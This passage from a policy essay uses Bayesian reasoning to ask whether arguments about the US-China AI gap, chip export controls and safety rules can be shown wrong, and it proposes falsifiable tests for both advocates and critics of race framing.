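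People who argue for selling chips also predict that sales will reduce China's drive to replace American chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 did not appear to be changing that drive. That finding was early, since none of the newly permitted chips had reached China by late February 2026. Nvidia made some licensed sales later that year but had stopped them by late November, according to Deccan Chronicle, so the prediction has hardly been tested.

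### When a reading counts as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a reading should change someone's mind. For a view *V*, a rival view *R* and a reading *E*,

odds of V against R after E = odds before E × P(E given V) / P(E given R).

The reading supports *V* only if it was more likely under *V* than under *R*. If it was equally likely under both, the fraction is 1 and the reading gives no reason to change one's mind.

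Suppose one view is that controls slow China considerably and the other is that they hardly matter. With invented numbers, a lag of more than six months has a 70 percent chance on the first view and a 40 percent chance on the second. Someone who initially considers the two views equally likely should become 64 percent confident in the first after seeing a lag that long, or 33 percent confident after seeing a lag of six months or less.

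An advocate of the controls can't count both a long lag and a short lag as evidence that they work. Whether or not the controls work, the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 100 percent. So if a long lag is more likely when the controls work, a short lag must be more likely when they don't.

RAND can avoid this mistake by defending a narrower view, that strict controls work but the first version was not strict. A strong DeepSeek model was about as likely under that view as under the view that controls never work, so R1 was weak evidence either way. RAND could reasonably say that R1 did not refute the case for controls, but the Foundation for American Innovation went too far if it meant that DeepSeek's success was evidence that controls work.

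Advocates can also explain a strong Chinese model by saying that its makers cheated. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, claimed Moonshot broke export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop K3. If he is right, K3 shows that enforcement failed and reveals little about what well-enforced controls would do. But he needs evidence of cheating other than K3's success, or every good Chinese model would count as proof of cheating.

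Accusations of distillation may be easier to check. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* suggests training new models on the outputs of several others and looking for traces of each teacher model in the student's language. Such a test could show that an accusation is wrong.

### Why the same advice can be right at every gap

"We are behind, so speed up" and "we are ahead, so carry on" can be consistent with each other. A doctor may likewise prescribe pills to a patient with high blood pressure and tell the patient to keep taking them once the pressure is normal, because the high reading shows a need for treatment and the normal one suggests that the treatment works.

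A doctor who prescribes blood pressure pills has trials showing that they work, and would change the prescription if the patient's pressure fell too low or stayed high. An advocate of light regulation needs similar evidence that it lengthens the US lead. Without that evidence, the advocate is only repeating the same advice whether the gap is small or large.

ChinaTalk's *AI Race* defends racing whatever the size of the gap. It says that the race has no clear endpoint and that even very short-term differences in capability threaten competitors with long-term consequences. If so, another month of lead is always worth having. That conclusion comes from premise 2, that a lead brings lasting power, so a new benchmark result does not strengthen it.

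Whether an extra month of lead is worth what a country gives up for it is a separate question. Suppose a country with a lead of *L* months has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−*L*/3)) of being ahead at some decisive moment. The formula is invented, but its shape is plausible because a small change in the lead affects the probability most when the two sides are level.

| Lead now | Chance of being ahead when it matters | Gain from one more month |
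|---|---|---|
| 12 months behind | 1.8% | 0.7 points |
| 6 months behind | 11.9% | 4.0 points |
| Level | 50.0% | 8.3 points |
| 6 months ahead | 88.1% | 3.1 points |
| 12 months ahead | 98.2% | 0.5 points |

Now suppose that gaining the month means skipping safety work, which raises the chance of a disaster by two percentage points, and that a disaster is as bad as being behind at the decisive moment. Speeding up is then worth it for a country level with its rival, or six months ahead or behind, but not for one a year ahead or behind. An advocate who recommends speed at every gap must think either that speed adds almost no risk of disaster or that losing is far worse than a disaster. Either belief is possible, but the advocate should defend it directly.

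### Advocates who state their conditions

The charge that gap arguments can't be shown wrong doesn't apply to Aschenbrenner, because his advice depends on the size of the lead. He thinks a country could slow down for safety with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one.

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, that policy should depend on three other conditions: whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two possibilities for each condition give eight possible worlds. If superintelligence is coming, copying is hard and China is racing, they say America should tighten export controls "to the limits of enforceability". If AI is levelling off, copying is easy and China is racing,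 they say controls do less good and might even undermine America's efforts to spread its own technology.

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress, the speed of copying and shifts in Chinese investment, and to update the odds of each world. This is much better than drawing the same lesson from every headline. But they don't say how fast copying must be to count as easy. They also advise hedging against the worst worlds even if those are unlikely, so someone who already wanted tight controls could justify keeping them despite almost any evidence.

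Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) is easier to test because it states a condition on which its conclusion depends. It accepts that a strict chip blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close, but supports looser controls because progress seemed to have "hit a wall" as of February. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and AI continued to improve quickly through the summer. By the commentary's own reasoning, the case for strict controls is now stronger.

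Scott Alexander's argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, also depends on a quantity, because he says that the safety rules under discussion are cheap compared with training a model. To gauge the cost of safety tests, he estimates the yearly budgets of two organisations that run them, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million. Together these budgets are about 0.003 percent of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026, and a hundred times as much would still be only 0.3 percent. If the rules took up a tenth of the spending, or delayed each model by months, he would have to reconsider.

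### The same test for the critics

Critics of race framing also hold a position that is hard to disprove, because they can call the race a fiction if China shows restraint and blame American talk if China starts racing. Transformer's article makes both claims, calling the race story a "dangerous fiction" and a possible "self-fulfilling prophecy", and Arbel and Tokson argue similarly.

The claims are compatible. A rumour that a bank is failing can be false on Monday and true by Friday because customers who believed it withdrew their money. But Friday's failure doesn't show that the rumour was true on Monday or that it caused the collapse, since the bank might have been failing anyway. Similarly, American talk could provoke a Chinese crash programme for AGI, but Chinese leaders would be about as likely to start one because they had noticed how good AI was getting. Neither side could use the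 programme as evidence without knowing more about its causes.

The right kind of evidence would be a record of Chinese officials changing their minds because of something Americans said. Transformer gives a small example. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. One remark can't establish much, but it concerns the mechanism the critics describe.

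The critics' advice can also be the same whatever the size of the gap. Arbel and Tokson say that a temporary military lead brings "only minimal rewards", and that a lead large enough to neutralise a rival's defences might provoke a pre-emptive strike. On their view, racing is therefore a mistake whether the lead is small or large. They could be right, as could someone who always favors racing, but their case then rests on the drawbacks of racing, and a finding that China is close behind does not strengthen it. To their credit, they want governments to weigh those drawbacks against the benefits, and that comparison could in principle favor some measures to extend the lead.

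### Tests to fix in advance

Both sides could make their claims easier to prove wrong by agreeing now on what would count against them. In the table, "lag" means Epoch AI's measure of how far Chinese models trail American ones, averaged over the period so that one release can't decide the result. The measure ranged from about 4.4 to 7.7 months between January and the start of September 2026. The thresholds are judgment calls, and people could choose others provided they did so before seeing the results.

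| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| **Claims used in gap arguments** | |
| Strict chip controls lengthen the American lead | The lag averages under four months in the second half of 2027, although the controls stayed in force and few advanced chips reached China |
| Selling chips keeps China dependent on America | Large sales resume for a year and Chinese chip output grows as fast as before |
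| Safety rules hand China the lead | A law requiring tests before release takes effect, and the lag over the next year is no more than two weeks shorter than the year before |
| A lead compounds once AI does most AI research | AI does most of the research at the leading American laboratories for a year and the lag does not grow |
| China's government is racing to AGI | Chinese chipmakers reach their production targets and the government still leaves the chips spread among many companies |
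| **Claims made by critics** | |
| China's government is not racing to AGI | By the end of 2027 it gives most of Huawei's new chips to one or two laboratories, or sets AGI as a binding target |
| American talk of a race would be what makes China race | China starts a crash programme after a year in which America has slowed down and dropped the talk |
| AI know-how leaks too fast for a long lead | The lag averages more than 12 months for a whole year |
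| Chip controls backfire by strengthening Chinese chipmakers | By the end of 2027 Nvidia's best chips are 17 times as powerful as Huawei's, which Feith thought possible |

None of these results would settle a claim on its own, because several policies will change at once. Suppose an advocate is 70 percent confident that strict controls work, and thinks a lag under four months has a 20 percent chance if the controls work and a 50 percent chance if they don't. A lag that short should reduce the advocate's confidence to about 48 percent. An advocate who expects to stay at 70 percent should explain now why a short lag is as likely with controls that work as with controls that don't.
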